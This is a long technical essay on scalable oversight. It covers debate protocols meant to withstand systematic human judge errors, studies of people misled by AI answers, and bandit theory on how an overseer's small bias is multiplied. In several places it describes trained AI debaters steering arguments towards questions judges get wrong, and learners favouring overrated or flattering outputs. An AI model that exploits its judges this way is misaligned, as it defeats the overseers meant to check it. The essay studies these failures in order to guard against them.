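The usual theory takes for granted that M(H) is safe. Irving thinks this is a lot to ask, since M would need enough answers to average out noise and would have to find questions that avoid every systematic error. In practice, developers are more likely to have a procedure N that would be safe if people made no mistakes, or perhaps only random ones. Irving's idea is to build a better protocol around N using a weaker assumption:

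H is wrong on at most a fraction ε′ of questions drawn from a distribution μ.

This allows those answers to be wrong by any amount and related to each other in any way. Irving hopes developers can use other means to handle the kinds of questions they already know people misjudge.

### Overruling human answers

In this version of debate, Alice argues for a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob chooses a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε′ of μ. Whenever the debate consults people on a question in that set, Bob can replace their answer with any answer he likes.

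If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if some argument for her claim survives an ε′-fraction of errors, because Bob will find any permitted set of answers that would overturn her argument.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim. If the assumption about H holds, Bob's set can consist of exactly the questions that people get wrong, and he can correct all of them. Alice can then use only correct answers in her argument, and N is reliable when the answers are correct, so the false claim loses.

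Bob can also overturn correct answers, so some true claims lose. Suppose an AI agent writes a paper claiming that a new training method makes models more honest. The claim requires that no test questions leaked into the training data, and Alice supports this with a single human answer about a log file. The claim also requires the method to work on other models, for which Alice cites nine replications. People judge eight of them successful, and a majority is enough. Let μ give equal weight to these ten human answers and let ε′ be 10%, so Bob can rewrite one.

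Bob can defeat the claim by changing the answer about the log file, whereas changing the verdicts on the replications would only work if he turned four of the eight successes into failures. Alice can repair the argument by offering five separate checks for leaked questions and requiring only that most of them find none.

| Evidence that nothing leaked | Human answers in the tree | Answers Bob can rewrite | Answers Bob needs to rewrite | Winner |
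|---|---|---|---|---|
| One log file | 10 | 1 | 1 | Bob |
| Five checks, all clean | 14 | 1 | 3 | Alice |

The repaired argument holds for any ε′ below 3/14 (about 21%), whereas an argument that needs 100 equally weighted answers to all be right fails even at an ε′ of 1%.

The rule limits only the total number of errors, so the errors need not be independent. But suppose all five checks rely on records that the AI agent wrote, and people trust those records too much. They could then be wrong on all five, which is 36% of the 14 questions. The assumption would be false, and Alice could win with a false claim. This is a realistic danger, since UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of research problems, warns that judges' biases are highly correlated across time and across people.

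If Alice loses, her claim may still be true. Developers could hold a second debate on its negation and treat the question as open if the negation also loses. Human mistakes contribute to the term ρε′T in the safety case's regret bound. If Irving's assumptions held, these mistakes would no longer make false claims win, and their contribution would disappear. However, debate could not confirm some true claims, and errors from simulated judges and imperfect training would remain.

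Irving is less sure what happens when the debaters have limited computing power, because Bob can then use only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently. A tendency to trust confident language is easier to describe than scattered, unrelated errors, which Bob can't correct unless he can find them.

### Ordinary questions and debate questions

Both the assumption about people and the limit on Bob depend on the distribution μ. Irving points out that μ could mean at least two very different things. It could be a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally encounter, or the induced distribution, meaning the questions that reach people once the debaters have learned to play well.

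Suppose people are always wrong on a particular 1% of ordinary questions and right on the rest. Trained debaters gain from human mistakes, so they learn to end their arguments on those questions, until half of the questions that reach human judges are of this kind. People's error rate is then 50% in debates, compared with 1% on ordinary questions, although their judgment hasn't got worse.

If Bob may overrule 1% of ordinary questions, he can correct every mistake, so false claims still lose. But he can also overrule half of the answers that debates use, and very few true claims will survive. If he may overrule only 1% of debate questions, he can correct only one in 50 of the wrong answers, and Alice can use the rest to support a false claim. A guarantee therefore requires the assumed human error rate and Bob's limit to be measured on the same distribution of questions. To be useful as well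 as safe, the protocol needs a low error rate on the questions that debates reach.

Knowing how much the two distributions can differ would help bound the error rate in debates. If no set of questions is more than C times as common in debates as in ordinary life, that rate is at most Cε′. In this example C is 50, but if it were 3, the error rate in debates could not exceed 3%.

Any limit on the fraction of wrong judgments must therefore specify which outputs it covers. As in the low-stakes argument, the relevant outputs are those the learner produces after training. The general bias term 2εT avoids the need to specify them only because ε limits the bias on every possible output, a much stronger requirement. If each of a million decisions ends in one human answer and a wrong answer causes a loss of 1, the error rates in the example give a total loss of 10,000 on ordinary questions and 500,000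 on debate questions.

Some evidence suggests that training moves debaters towards judges' mistakes. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. They caution that their own encouraging results with human judges concern average performance, because their debaters argued for assigned statements instead of looking for claims that judges would get wrong.

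Irving notes that developers can always observe the induced distribution by watching trained debaters, but may not know the natural one. A low human error rate on either distribution is still an assumption. Further training also changes the induced distribution, so an error rate measured on the current debaters may not hold for later ones.

### A snapshot of the debater

As stated, the rule has a practical problem, because Bob must choose a set from all possible questions. If each question is 100 binary digits long, a complete list of questions would have 2¹⁰⁰ entries.

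Irving's solution borrows from cross-examination, an earlier debate technique that questions a saved copy of a debater. Once Bob has seen the question under debate, the developers save a copy of him, called Cliff. They ask Cliff whether a human answer is open to rewriting, and reset him after each query so that his choices can't depend on earlier queries. They also draw sample questions from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many. With 10,000 samples, Cliff would reject about 100 if his rejection rate were 1% and about 200 if it were 2%, so the two rates are easy to tell apart. This check needs no human answers, but it requires knowing μ well enough to sample from it.

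Alice and Bob then debate as usual, and Bob can rewrite any answer that Cliff rejects. Alice can predict what Cliff will reject, so she can choose an argument that avoids those questions. The protocol still protects against false claims, because Cliff can reject exactly the questions that people get wrong.

Cliff must work out which answers will matter before hearing Alice's argument, which is difficult. Irving suggests building up Cliff's choices gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but does not know how. Questions in different branches may overlap, so developers can't simply give each branch its own share of the rejections. The method would also be hard to try out with human debaters because, as UK AISI notes about cross-examination, nobody can save and restore a person's state of mind.

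### Choosing the error rate

In the comments on Irving's proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could verify ε′ by experiment. For many important questions, there are no known correct answers to compare with the human answers.

Irving offered two partial answers. The first is to compare the usual judgments with more accurate ones, which developers can sometimes get by spending more, for example on a team of experts with plenty of time. If developers also know μ, which is hard to know, this comparison gives them some idea of ε′. The second, which Irving admitted "isn't amazing", is to raise ε′ until the system stops making progress on its task and then lower it slightly.

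Both answers have a serious weakness. Comparing judges, like comparing supervisors in weak-to-strong training, misses any errors they share. Suppose ordinary judges are wrong on 5% of questions and experts are wrong on 3%, all of which the ordinary judges also get wrong. The two groups disagree on only 2% of questions, so developers would greatly underestimate ε′. Choosing ε′ by usefulness gives the largest error allowance that developers can accept, but the actual error rate may be higher.

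Wei Dai also doubted that many claims have arguments that survive an ε′-fraction of errors. In his analogy, an oracle that knows whether any given program will eventually stop replaces the human judges, and the debate is about one program. The programs relevant to it are a tiny fraction of all possible programs, so Bob can change the oracle's answer for every one of them, and Alice loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle.

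Irving's reply did not address this analogy, which is a strong objection if μ covers a very broad range of questions. If questions about AI research are 0.1% of what people normally encounter and ε′ is 1%, Bob can overrule every human answer in a debate about AI research. If μ covers only the questions that debates reach, he can overrule just a small share of the answers, but developers have to show that people are rarely wrong on those questions.

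Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued for a much more detailed theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated, and manipulation produces errors in a predictable direction. Irving's framework can handle some of this by treating a manipulative wording as a different question from a neutral one, which makes the debaters' choice of words part of the induced distribution. In their detective-story experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the story's evidence the same and changed only the argument. Each of the four types of rhetorical trick seemed to move verdicts towards the side that used it, by 7.1 to 11.1 percentage points, though only the combined effect was statistically significant.

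### How real judges respond to an AI's answer

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people who had to evaluate an AI system they knew to be usually but not always right. In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. They made an initial guess, questioned a language model, and then gave a final answer. When asked directly beforehand, the model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

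People's final answers were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. Each of the 192 people had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them reached the right answer, so the error rate on these questions was 62.5%. The overall accuracy implies an error rate of only about 18% on the questions the model had got right. If the same people, using the same method, saw only questions the model had got wrong, their error rate would therefore rise from 29% to more than 60%. Even this may be optimistic, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model changed its position and argued for the right answer.

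Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers, much like a very short debate. This did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but it seemed to help on the questions the model had got wrong.

The second study gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received AI-generated suggestions about what to check. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without, which was not a significant difference. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%.

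Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. This was true even of a later group offered $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Someone who has read a wrong answer that is mostly accurate can easily find sources that support parts of it.

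These findings are a problem for Irving's suggestion of measuring ε′ with more careful judgments, since extra research can strengthen an error that the AI introduced. Experts who hadn't seen the AI's answer might do better. But the studies don't estimate ε′ for debate. Most participants were non-experts answering hard questions, whereas a recursive debate is supposed to end in easy ones. The models are also long out of date, and nobody had trained them to mislead the participants.

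Studies of debate itself give somewhat better results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1% among those with mainstream views and from 62.0% to 69.0% among sceptics. With a single AI adviser, the accuracy of people with mainstream views fell from 63.4% to 55.9%.

Judges' confidence can also help locate some errors. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgments people made with at least 85% confidence, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but this meant discarding nearly three-quarters of the judgments.

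### Later protocols

Two protocols from 2026 also require arguments that can withstand some wrong answers, though mainly to reduce the number of questions people must answer. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses a single AI instead of two debaters. It calls a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the answers it receives change. This fraction is counted over the questions the computation itself asks, so a low human error rate on ordinary questions would not be enough.

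In one version, the AI uses cryptography to commit to a full list of questions and answers and to prove that they lead to its conclusion. The verifier then asks people a random sample of the questions. If more than 1% of the listed answers differ from what people would say, the chance that 500 checks find no differences is less than 1%.

This catches an AI that misreports human answers, but not human errors. In the simplest case, where no question depends on an earlier answer, a robust computation can tolerate some of both kinds of error. If it can withstand changes to 2% of its answers, its conclusion holds when people are wrong on 1% and the AI misreports another 1%. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people, though a vote would not remove a bias that most people share.

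*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) returns to two debaters, Alice and Bob. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which of them are true. Bob wins immediately if he can show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a person answers the final question.

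Fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the theory of computation written here as s, measures this sensitivity. Suppose a claim is true if most of the published papers on a topic support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, she must be lying about at least a quarter of the papers she cites as support, so a random check of those papers catches a lie with probability at least 1/4, and s is 4. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single lie is enough to change the result, and s is 50.

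When an argument has d levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/sᵈ. With s = 4 and three levels, this is 1/64, so 300 repetitions would miss a false claim less than 1% of the time. A full check of three levels with 99 subclaims at each step would take 970,299 final questions. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that can only ask people questions, without knowing how they reach their answers, needs on the order of sᵈ questions.

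Limiting sensitivity in this way doesn't protect the debate from human error. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal analyses of debate and of single-AI protocols treat human judgments as correct by definition. Li and colleagues' protocol does too, since Alice wins if her last answer matches the human's.

Suppose people answer up to a fraction ε′ of the final questions incorrectly, and the developers make Bob follow the calculated probabilities. A true claim can then lose with probability as high as ε′, and a false one with probability as low as 1/64 − ε′. Developers can be sure of telling them apart only if ε′ is below 1/128, or about 0.8%. With six levels instead of three, ε′ would have to be below about 0.012%. If Bob can choose the subclaims himself, he can defeat a true claim every time by choosing ones that lead to a question people get wrong.

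Nobody has yet combined Irving's rule with a protocol for debaters that have limited computing power. UK AISI lists a version of this as an open problem, asking whether prover-estimator debate could let the estimator block questions that exploit systematic human bias.

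## Linear bandits and comparison feedback: how a small error is multiplied

Debaters can make a few human errors very harmful by steering arguments towards them, but an overseer's errors can also become more harmful when nobody exploits them on purpose. A learner with thousands of possible outputs can't try each one many times, so it generalises from the outputs it has tried, and an error in one grade then affects its estimates for other outputs. By the general inequality, true regret is at most judged regret plus 2εT. But when a learner generalises from biased grades, judged regret can also grow in proportion to T, and true regret can then be much larger than 2εT.

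### Learning from features

Researchers have studied this problem most thoroughly in linear bandits. Each action has a list of d numbers, called its features, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner knows the features but not the weights. In each round it picks an action, observes a noisy reward for that action only, and updates its estimate of the weights. (This literature uses rewards, where higher is better, instead of losses.) If the actions are answers to a question, the features might include length, technical level and the number of sources cited.

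The features let a learner judge actions it has never tried. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) gives the example of news recommendation, which typically has hundreds of features and 100 to 1,000 times as many articles. Over T rounds, a learner that treats k actions separately has worst-case regret of order √(kT), while one that uses d features has regret of order d√T. With a million articles, 100 features and a million rounds, and leaving out constants and logarithms, regret is 100,000 for the learner that uses the features and 1,000,000 for the one that doesn't, which is no better than recommending the worst article every time.

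### A wrong formula or a wrong overseer

Real rewards rarely follow a linear formula exactly, so theorists also study "misspecified" linear bandits. Write a for an action's features, θ for the weights and a·θ for the weighted sum. The learner then observes

a·θ + e(a) + noise,

where the error e(a) is never larger than ε in size. Most of these papers treat the learner's formula as wrong and the reward as right, so a·θ + e(a) is what people really want.

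With a biased overseer, the roles reverse. The true reward is a·θ, and e(a) is the overseer's bias. The learner receives exactly the same data in both cases, so a bound for misspecified bandits also limits the judged regret of a learner with a biased overseer. Measuring regret by true rewards instead changes it by at most 2ε per round. (If the true reward also departs from the linear formula, by up to α, then α + ε takes the place of ε in the learner's bound.)

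*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) measures regret by a·θ alone, so its results apply to a biased overseer without this adjustment.

### Where the factor of √d comes from

Lattimore and colleagues prove that a learner can keep its regret in a misspecified linear bandit within a constant times

√(dT log(Tk)) + εT√d log T.

The first term is the usual regret from learning with noisy rewards. The second grows linearly with T and contains the error multiplied by √d.

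This factor comes from least squares, the standard way to fit a linear formula. Leave out noise and let b(a) be the overseer's bias on action a, so the judged reward is r(a) = a·θ + b(a). If the learner gives a fraction ρ(a) of its trials to each action, least squares estimates the weights as

θ̂ = G⁻¹ Σ ρ(a) r(a) a, where G = Σ ρ(a) a aᵀ.

The matrix G describes how well the trials cover each direction in the space of features. Without bias, θ̂ equals θ. With bias, the predicted reward of any action c is off by

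c·θ̂ − c·θ = Σ ρ(a) b(a) (c·G⁻¹a).

The last factor, c·G⁻¹a, is the influence that a grade for a has on the prediction for c. No bias exceeds ε, and an average of absolute values is never larger than the square root of the average square, so the size of the error is at most

ε Σ ρ(a) |c·G⁻¹a| ≤ ε √(Σ ρ(a) (c·G⁻¹a)²) = ε √(c·G⁻¹c).

Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the learner can always choose its trials so that c·G⁻¹c is at most d for every action, and that no choice achieves a lower maximum. The prediction error is therefore at most ε√d.

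In a simple case that reaches this limit, there are 100 features and the learner tries 100 answers, each with a different feature at 1 and the others at 0. The overseer grades each answer 0.01 too high, so the learner overestimates every weight by 0.01. For an untried answer with all 100 features at 0.1, the predicted reward is a tenth of the sum of the weights, so it is too high by 0.1 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.10, ten times the bias on any single grade. If each grade instead had independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the errors would mostly cancel, and the prediction would have a standard deviation of only 0.01.

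Lattimore and colleagues use this calculation in an algorithm that runs in episodes. In each one, the learner spreads its trials over a small set of actions that nearly satisfies the theorem, fits the weights, and discards every action whose predicted reward is too far below the best. The next episode uses twice as many trials. An episode may discard the best remaining action, but some action at most about ε√d worse will survive. This can happen in each of roughly log T episodes, which explains the log T in the second term. A learner that knows ε can avoid that factor by discarding actions more cautiously.

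For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the direct effect of bias is at most 2ε = 0.02 per round, while ε√d is 0.10. Over a million rounds with 10,000 actions, again ignoring constants, the noise term is about 48,000 and the bias term is 100,000 for a learner that knows ε. Switching from judged to true regret can add another 20,000. For a learner that doesn't know ε, the bias term is multiplied by log T, which is about 14. It then exceeds a million, the largest possible regret, so the bound is uninformative. With 2,500 features, ε√d would be 0.50, or half the reward scale, even though no grade is off by more than 0.01.

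### Whether a better learner could avoid it

A learner can avoid the factor of √d by trying nearly every action, but features are meant to make that unnecessary. Lattimore and colleagues show that, without noise, when d = 100 and ε = 0.01, about 630 well-chosen trials are enough to find an action within roughly 0.30 of the best, however many actions there are. The 0.30 is three times ε√d because of the constants in the bound. Getting much closer can require a number of trials that grows exponentially with d.

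Their lower bound relies on a fact about spaces with many dimensions, which have room for far more than d directions that are all nearly at right angles to one another. Let each of k actions point in such a direction, and let θ point in the direction of the best action, which has a reward of δ. The other actions then have true rewards close to zero. An overseer who grades the best action correctly and gives all the others exactly zero is never off by more than ε, provided that δ is no larger than

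ε √((d − 1)/(8 ln k)).

The small differences among the other rewards would have revealed θ, but the overseer rounds them all to zero, so the learner gets no useful information until it happens to try the best action.

With a million actions, 10,000 features and ε = 0.01, δ is about 0.095. Without bias or noise, 10,000 well-chosen trials would determine all the weights. With this overseer, a learner has at most a 10% chance of finding the best action within 100,000 rounds. Each round spent on another action loses at least 0.085 in true reward, so the expected true regret is at least about 8,000, compared with 2εT = 2,000. The overseer always ranks the best action first, so most of this regret is also judged regret.

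The proven damage is less severe for smaller problems. With 100 features and 10,000 actions, δ is about 1.2 times ε, while the upper bound contains a factor of 10. The true worst case could be anywhere in between. The lower bound also stops growing once the learner has had time to try every action, so it matters most when there are at least as many actions as rounds, as is usual for a model that writes text.

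### Why a good average can mislead

Ordinary supervised learning has no factor of √d because it measures average error on the kind of examples the learner trained on. In the earlier example, a test on the 100 single-feature answers and the mixed one, each counted once, would give a root-mean-square error of about 0.014. That is close to the overseer's own error of 0.01, even though the prediction for the mixed answer is off by 0.10.

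A bandit learner looks for the action with the highest predicted reward rather than picking at random from the test set, so it is more likely to choose actions whose reward is overestimated. Similarly, a reward model can predict raters' choices accurately on average but overrate the particular outputs that a language model learns to produce.

### Errors on one or two actions

The lower bound relies on a small bias on a great many actions, but a large error on a single action is also enough. Ghosh and colleagues prove that any learner that achieves the optimal regret of order d√T on every exactly linear problem must have regret proportional to T on some problem where only one action departs from the linear pattern.

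The proof starts with a linear problem with about √T actions. A learner with regret of order √T can pick inferior actions only about √T times in total, so it must pick at least one of them only a few times. If the reward of that action is raised until it is the best, the learner still rarely tries it and so loses a fixed amount in nearly every round.

In this theorem, the altered reward is the true one and the linear formula is wrong. With a biased overseer, the altered reward would instead be the overseer's grade, and the learner would be ignoring an answer that the overseer overrates. Its true regret could then be low even though its judged regret would be high. The bias increases true regret when the learner finds the overrated answer and the bias exceeds that answer's gap, as with the flattering answer.

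Generalisation can cause true regret even when the overseer ranks every action correctly. Ghosh and colleagues prove that OFUL, a leading linear bandit algorithm, can fail with just two actions and one feature. OFUL picks the action with the highest plausible reward given its data. Suppose action A has a feature value of 1, action B has 2, and the true weight is 0.05, so the true rewards are 0.05 and 0.10. The overseer scores both actions 0.20 too low.

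| | Feature | True reward | Judged reward | Weight implied by the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.05 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| B | 2 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.05 |

Both grades imply a negative weight, so the action with the smaller feature value has the higher predicted reward, and OFUL eventually settles on A. From then on, its data comes only from A, and it predicts −0.30 for B. OFUL loses 0.05 per round, or about 500 over 10,000 rounds.

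Such a uniform shift would not affect Hedge, but it distorts OFUL's estimates because OFUL's formula has no constant term to absorb it. Giving every action an extra feature equal to 1 would solve the problem, but only because the bias is uniform.

Ghosh and colleagues propose testing for linearity first. Their algorithm samples d + 1 actions, uses d of them to predict the reward of the remaining one, and ignores the features from then on if the prediction is too far off. This works when most actions depart from the linear pattern. It is much less reliable when only one action does. With 100 features and 10,000 actions, a random sample of 101 would include that action only 1% of the time. The test also can't detect a bias that is itself linear in the features. If the overseer adds a fixed bonus for each source cited and the number of sources is a feature, the grades still fit a linear formula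 perfectly, but the formula has the wrong weights.

### When the gap is large enough

Bias does no lasting harm to a learner that treats actions separately if the gap between the best action and the next best is above 2ε. A learner that generalises needs a wider gap, because its predictions can be off by ε√d.

*On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) puts the threshold at about Δ/√d, where Δ is the smallest gap. In its setting, the available actions can change from round to round. If the error is below the threshold, up to logarithmic factors, a suitable learner's regret is with high probability at most of order d²/Δ, however long it runs. If the error is above the threshold, then on some problems any learner with sublinear regret elsewhere loses about Δ per round until the number of rounds exceeds the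 number of actions. After that, the learner can do better by ignoring the features.

With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is a gap of about 0.10, while a gap of 0.02 guarantees that the overseer ranks the best action first. For gaps between these values, the overseer still ranks the best action first, but a learner that relies on features may not find it in any reasonable time. These figures leave out the constants, which are large in the proofs, so they show how the threshold scales but not where it lies in a particular application.

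Zhang and colleagues' algorithm achieves this by discarding data. When a learner fits its formula to n grades, its margin of error for bias grows as ε√n, so the margin grows without limit if the learner uses every grade. Their algorithm keeps a grade only if it was still quite uncertain about the action being graded. It keeps at most on the order of d²/Δ² grades, and by then it can tell the best action from the rest.

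The simulated test problems had 16 features, 100 actions, an error of 0.02 and a gap of about 0.18. Over 10,000 rounds, OFUL had an average regret of 405, of which about 5 came from the last 1,000 rounds. The selective algorithm had an average regret of 236, with none in the last 1,000, but this rose to 1,790 when it discarded too much. In a second test, the learner had to pick the cat from pairs of cat and dog photographs. A related algorithm reached constant regret for errors up to 0.1, but with an error of 0.5, the selective algorithm did much worse at every setting.

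The overseer's accuracy matters most for the best actions, since large errors on very poor ones may not affect the choice. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this by limiting the error on each action to a fraction ρ of its gap, which is how much worse it is than the best action. With ρ = 0.05, the error can be up to 0.005 on an action with a gap of 0.10 and up to 0.025 on one with a gap of 0.50, but the best action must have no error. The best action then stays the same, and regret can be of order √T if ρ is at most of order 1/√d.

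This plausibly describes an overseer who misjudges only poor work, but not raters who reward agreement, since the flattering answer had a bias of 0.15 and a gap of only 0.10.

### Budgets for the total error

Limiting every error is too pessimistic if the overseer is usually right, so bandit researchers often limit the total error instead. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) introduced such a model in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, with click fraud and fake reviews in mind. Their budget C adds up the largest error in each round, so a persistent bias of size ε over T rounds gives C = εT. Amir and colleagues later used the same budget for learners with full feedback.

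Under bandit feedback, even a small C can permanently eliminate the best action, because standard algorithms stop trying an action once the others clearly seem better. Lykouris and colleagues point out that corrupting on the order of log T early rounds can be enough to do this. An overseer who underrates the best action at first could therefore cause regret that keeps growing long after the errors have stopped.

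They solve this by running several versions of the learner at different speeds. The slower versions act rarely, so they receive only a small share of the corrupted rewards, and they can override the faster ones. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) uses a simpler method that keeps giving apparently bad actions a few trials instead of dropping them for good. In each period, the algorithm relies only on rewards from the period before, so early errors lose their influence.

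With ten actions, nine of them worse than the best by 0.10, and C = 30, the corruption term in the bound of Lykouris and colleagues is 27,000, leaving out constants and logarithms. Gupta and colleagues add the regret from corruption to the ordinary regret from learning instead of multiplying the two, so their whole bound is 390, of which 300 comes from corruption. They also measure regret by the uncorrupted rewards. Neither method helps against a persistent bias, since C then grows in proportion to T.

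For linear bandits, the size of the corruption term depends on which errors count. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues distinguish two totals. C∞ takes the largest error on any action in each round, while C takes only the error on the action the learner picked. Up to logarithmic factors, the best possible regret is

d√T + min(√d C∞, dC).

A constant bias of ε on some action in every round gives C∞ = εT, so the first term in the minimum is again εT√d. With d = 100, ε = 0.01 and a million rounds, this term equals 100,000. If the actions the learner picks have an average error of only 0.0005, C is 500 and the second term is 50,000. But we can't assume C will be this low, because a learner seeking high grades tends to pick overrated actions.

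To achieve the √d C∞ term in general, the learner must randomize its actions. An adversary who can predict the next action can put the whole error on it, which makes the two totals equal and raises the term to dC∞. An overseer with a fixed bias does not react to the learner this way, so deterministic methods such as that of Lattimore and colleagues do equally well.

The budget also explains why errors proportional to the gap are manageable. If the error on each chosen action is at most ρ times its gap, C is at most ρ times the regret. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound becomes

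regret ≤ d√T + dρ × regret.

With d = 100 and ρ = 0.005, half the regret cancels, which leaves a bound of 2d√T. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues use the connection to handle these errors with algorithms built for corruption. This argument requires ρ < 1/d, and they also give a specialised algorithm with the optimal rate.

### Learning from comparisons

Human feedback for language models usually consists of comparisons instead of numerical grades. In the setting Shi and colleagues study, M sources compare the learner's output with that of a fixed reference policy in each round, and each source states which it prefers. An ideal judge would prefer the learner's output with probability p*, and a source prefers it with probability p. Each source has an error budget ω, which is the most that the differences between p and p* can add up to over all T rounds.

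They measure regret by the ideal judge's preferences. If the best policy would beat the reference 60% of the time and the learner's policy 55% of the time, the learner loses 0.05 in that round. Their algorithm has regret of order

√(T/M) + ω,

leaving out logarithms and a factor for the complexity of the reward model. With 10,000 rounds, a single source and ω = 100, which is an average deviation of one percentage point, the two terms are 100 each and the total is 200. With 100 sources, the total is still 110, because more sources do not remove a bias they share.

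If the learner must also discover how its actions change its surroundings, as a robot must, the bound gains another term of order √T. Extra sources don't reduce this term either, because they all judge the same attempt.

No algorithm can do better than the larger of √(T/M) and ω, up to logarithmic factors. The proof for ω again uses two actions that the feedback makes indistinguishable. With the same T and ω, one action would beat the reference 51% of the time and the other 50%, but all the sources answer as if both were at 50%. Their total deviation of at most 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 is within the budget, and the learner loses 50 on average.

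A learner that doesn't account for possible bias can do far worse. Shi and colleagues consider one that pools all the comparisons, fits a reward model by least squares and sets its margin of error to cover only noise. In the worst case, its regret is at least of order min(ω√T, T). The table compares the two learners for T = 10,000 and M = 1, ignoring constant factors.

| Total deviation ω | Bound for the robust learner | Worst case for the naive learner |
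|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | at least 100 |
| 10 | 110 | at least 1,000 |
| 100 | 200 | at least 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | at least 10,000 |

At ω = 100, the naive learner's regret can be of the same order as T, so it may gain almost nothing from training. The fitted reward model is biased too, and its margin of error is too narrow to include the true rewards. The learner then chooses outputs that only seem promising, and can keep doing so for many rounds.

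The robust learner gives less weight to comparisons when its model is very uncertain about them. Otherwise, a wrong answer about an unfamiliar output would change the fit a lot, because there is little other data to balance it. With this weighting, the regret from bias is additive, but it still grows in proportion to T if the bias persists. At an average deviation of 0.01 over a million rounds, ω is 10,000, and the robust learner's regret bound is 11,000.

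The algorithm also needs an upper limit on ω in advance, and the guarantee no longer holds if the actual deviation exceeds that limit. Shi and colleagues suggest √(T/M) as a default, which is 1,000 for a million rounds and one source. An overseer who is off by one percentage point on average would have a total deviation ten times this default.

Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, count wrong labels instead. An adversary sees the pair of outputs and the correct label, and may reverse up to C labels. A bias that lowers an output's chance of winning from 62% to 61% has the same effect as reversing one label in a hundred, so C is again about 100 over 10,000 rounds. Their algorithm's regret, measured in reward, is of order

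(d√T + dC)/κ,

where κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns differences in reward into probabilities of winning.

Dividing by κ can multiply the error considerably. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a drop in win probability from 50% to 49% lowers the implied difference in reward by only 0.04. An output whose reward is higher by 4 wins 98.2% of the time, and a drop to 97.2% lowers the implied difference by about 0.45, roughly eleven times as much. For this formula, Di and colleagues give a refined algorithm that removes the division by κ from the √T term, but not from the term for reversed labels.

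## Biased scores for groups: when the form of the bias is known

A learner that guards against every kind of bias still has regret proportional to T if the bias persists. It can do better if it knows what the bias depends on. *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback* studies an evaluator who shifts each score by an amount that depends only on the candidate's group. The learner knows which group each candidate belongs to, but not the size or direction of the shift. This is enough to remove the linear term from the regret.

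### Two candidates and a blank paper

Each candidate has d known features x and a group label z, which is +1 or −1. When the learner picks a candidate, it observes

score = x·γ + zω + noise.

Here x·γ is the candidate's true merit, ω is the unknown shift, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If ω is negative, the evaluator marks group +1 down and group −1 up by the same amount. Regret is measured in true merit, which the learner never sees.

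Suppose an examiner's shift ω is −0.10 and the learner can pick any of these in each round:

| | Group | True merit | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | +1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Candidate B | −1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Blank paper | −1 | 0 | 0.10 |

A learner that treats the scores as accurate settles on B and loses 0.10 per round, or 100,000 over a million rounds. Collecting more scores for A and B doesn't help, because an unbiased examiner would give the same scores if B were the better candidate.

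The blank paper solves this. Its features are all zero, so its merit is zero whatever the weights are, and its average score of 0.10 must come entirely from the shift. The learner can then work out that

merit of A − merit of B = score of A − score of B + 2 × score of the blank paper,

which is 0.45 − 0.55 + 0.20 = 0.10, so A is better.

Each round spent on a blank paper, however, loses 0.55 in merit. Ten thousand such rounds would be enough to estimate the shift to within about 0.01, and would lose 5,500 in total. That is worthwhile over a million rounds, but OFUL and similar algorithms won't do it, even if they are given the groups. They pick only actions that might be the best, and a blank paper clearly isn't, so their regret can be linear.

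### Estimating the shift and subtracting it

The paper's own algorithm, Fair Phased Elimination, works in phases and doubles its precision each time. A phase has up to four steps:

1. The algorithm compares candidates within each group. Everyone in a group has the same shift, so the shift doesn't affect their ranking. Candidates who score clearly below the best in their group drop out.
2. It makes separate picks to estimate the shift. These can include candidates who have already dropped out. The algorithm looks for the mix of candidates that gives the required precision at the lowest estimated loss of merit.
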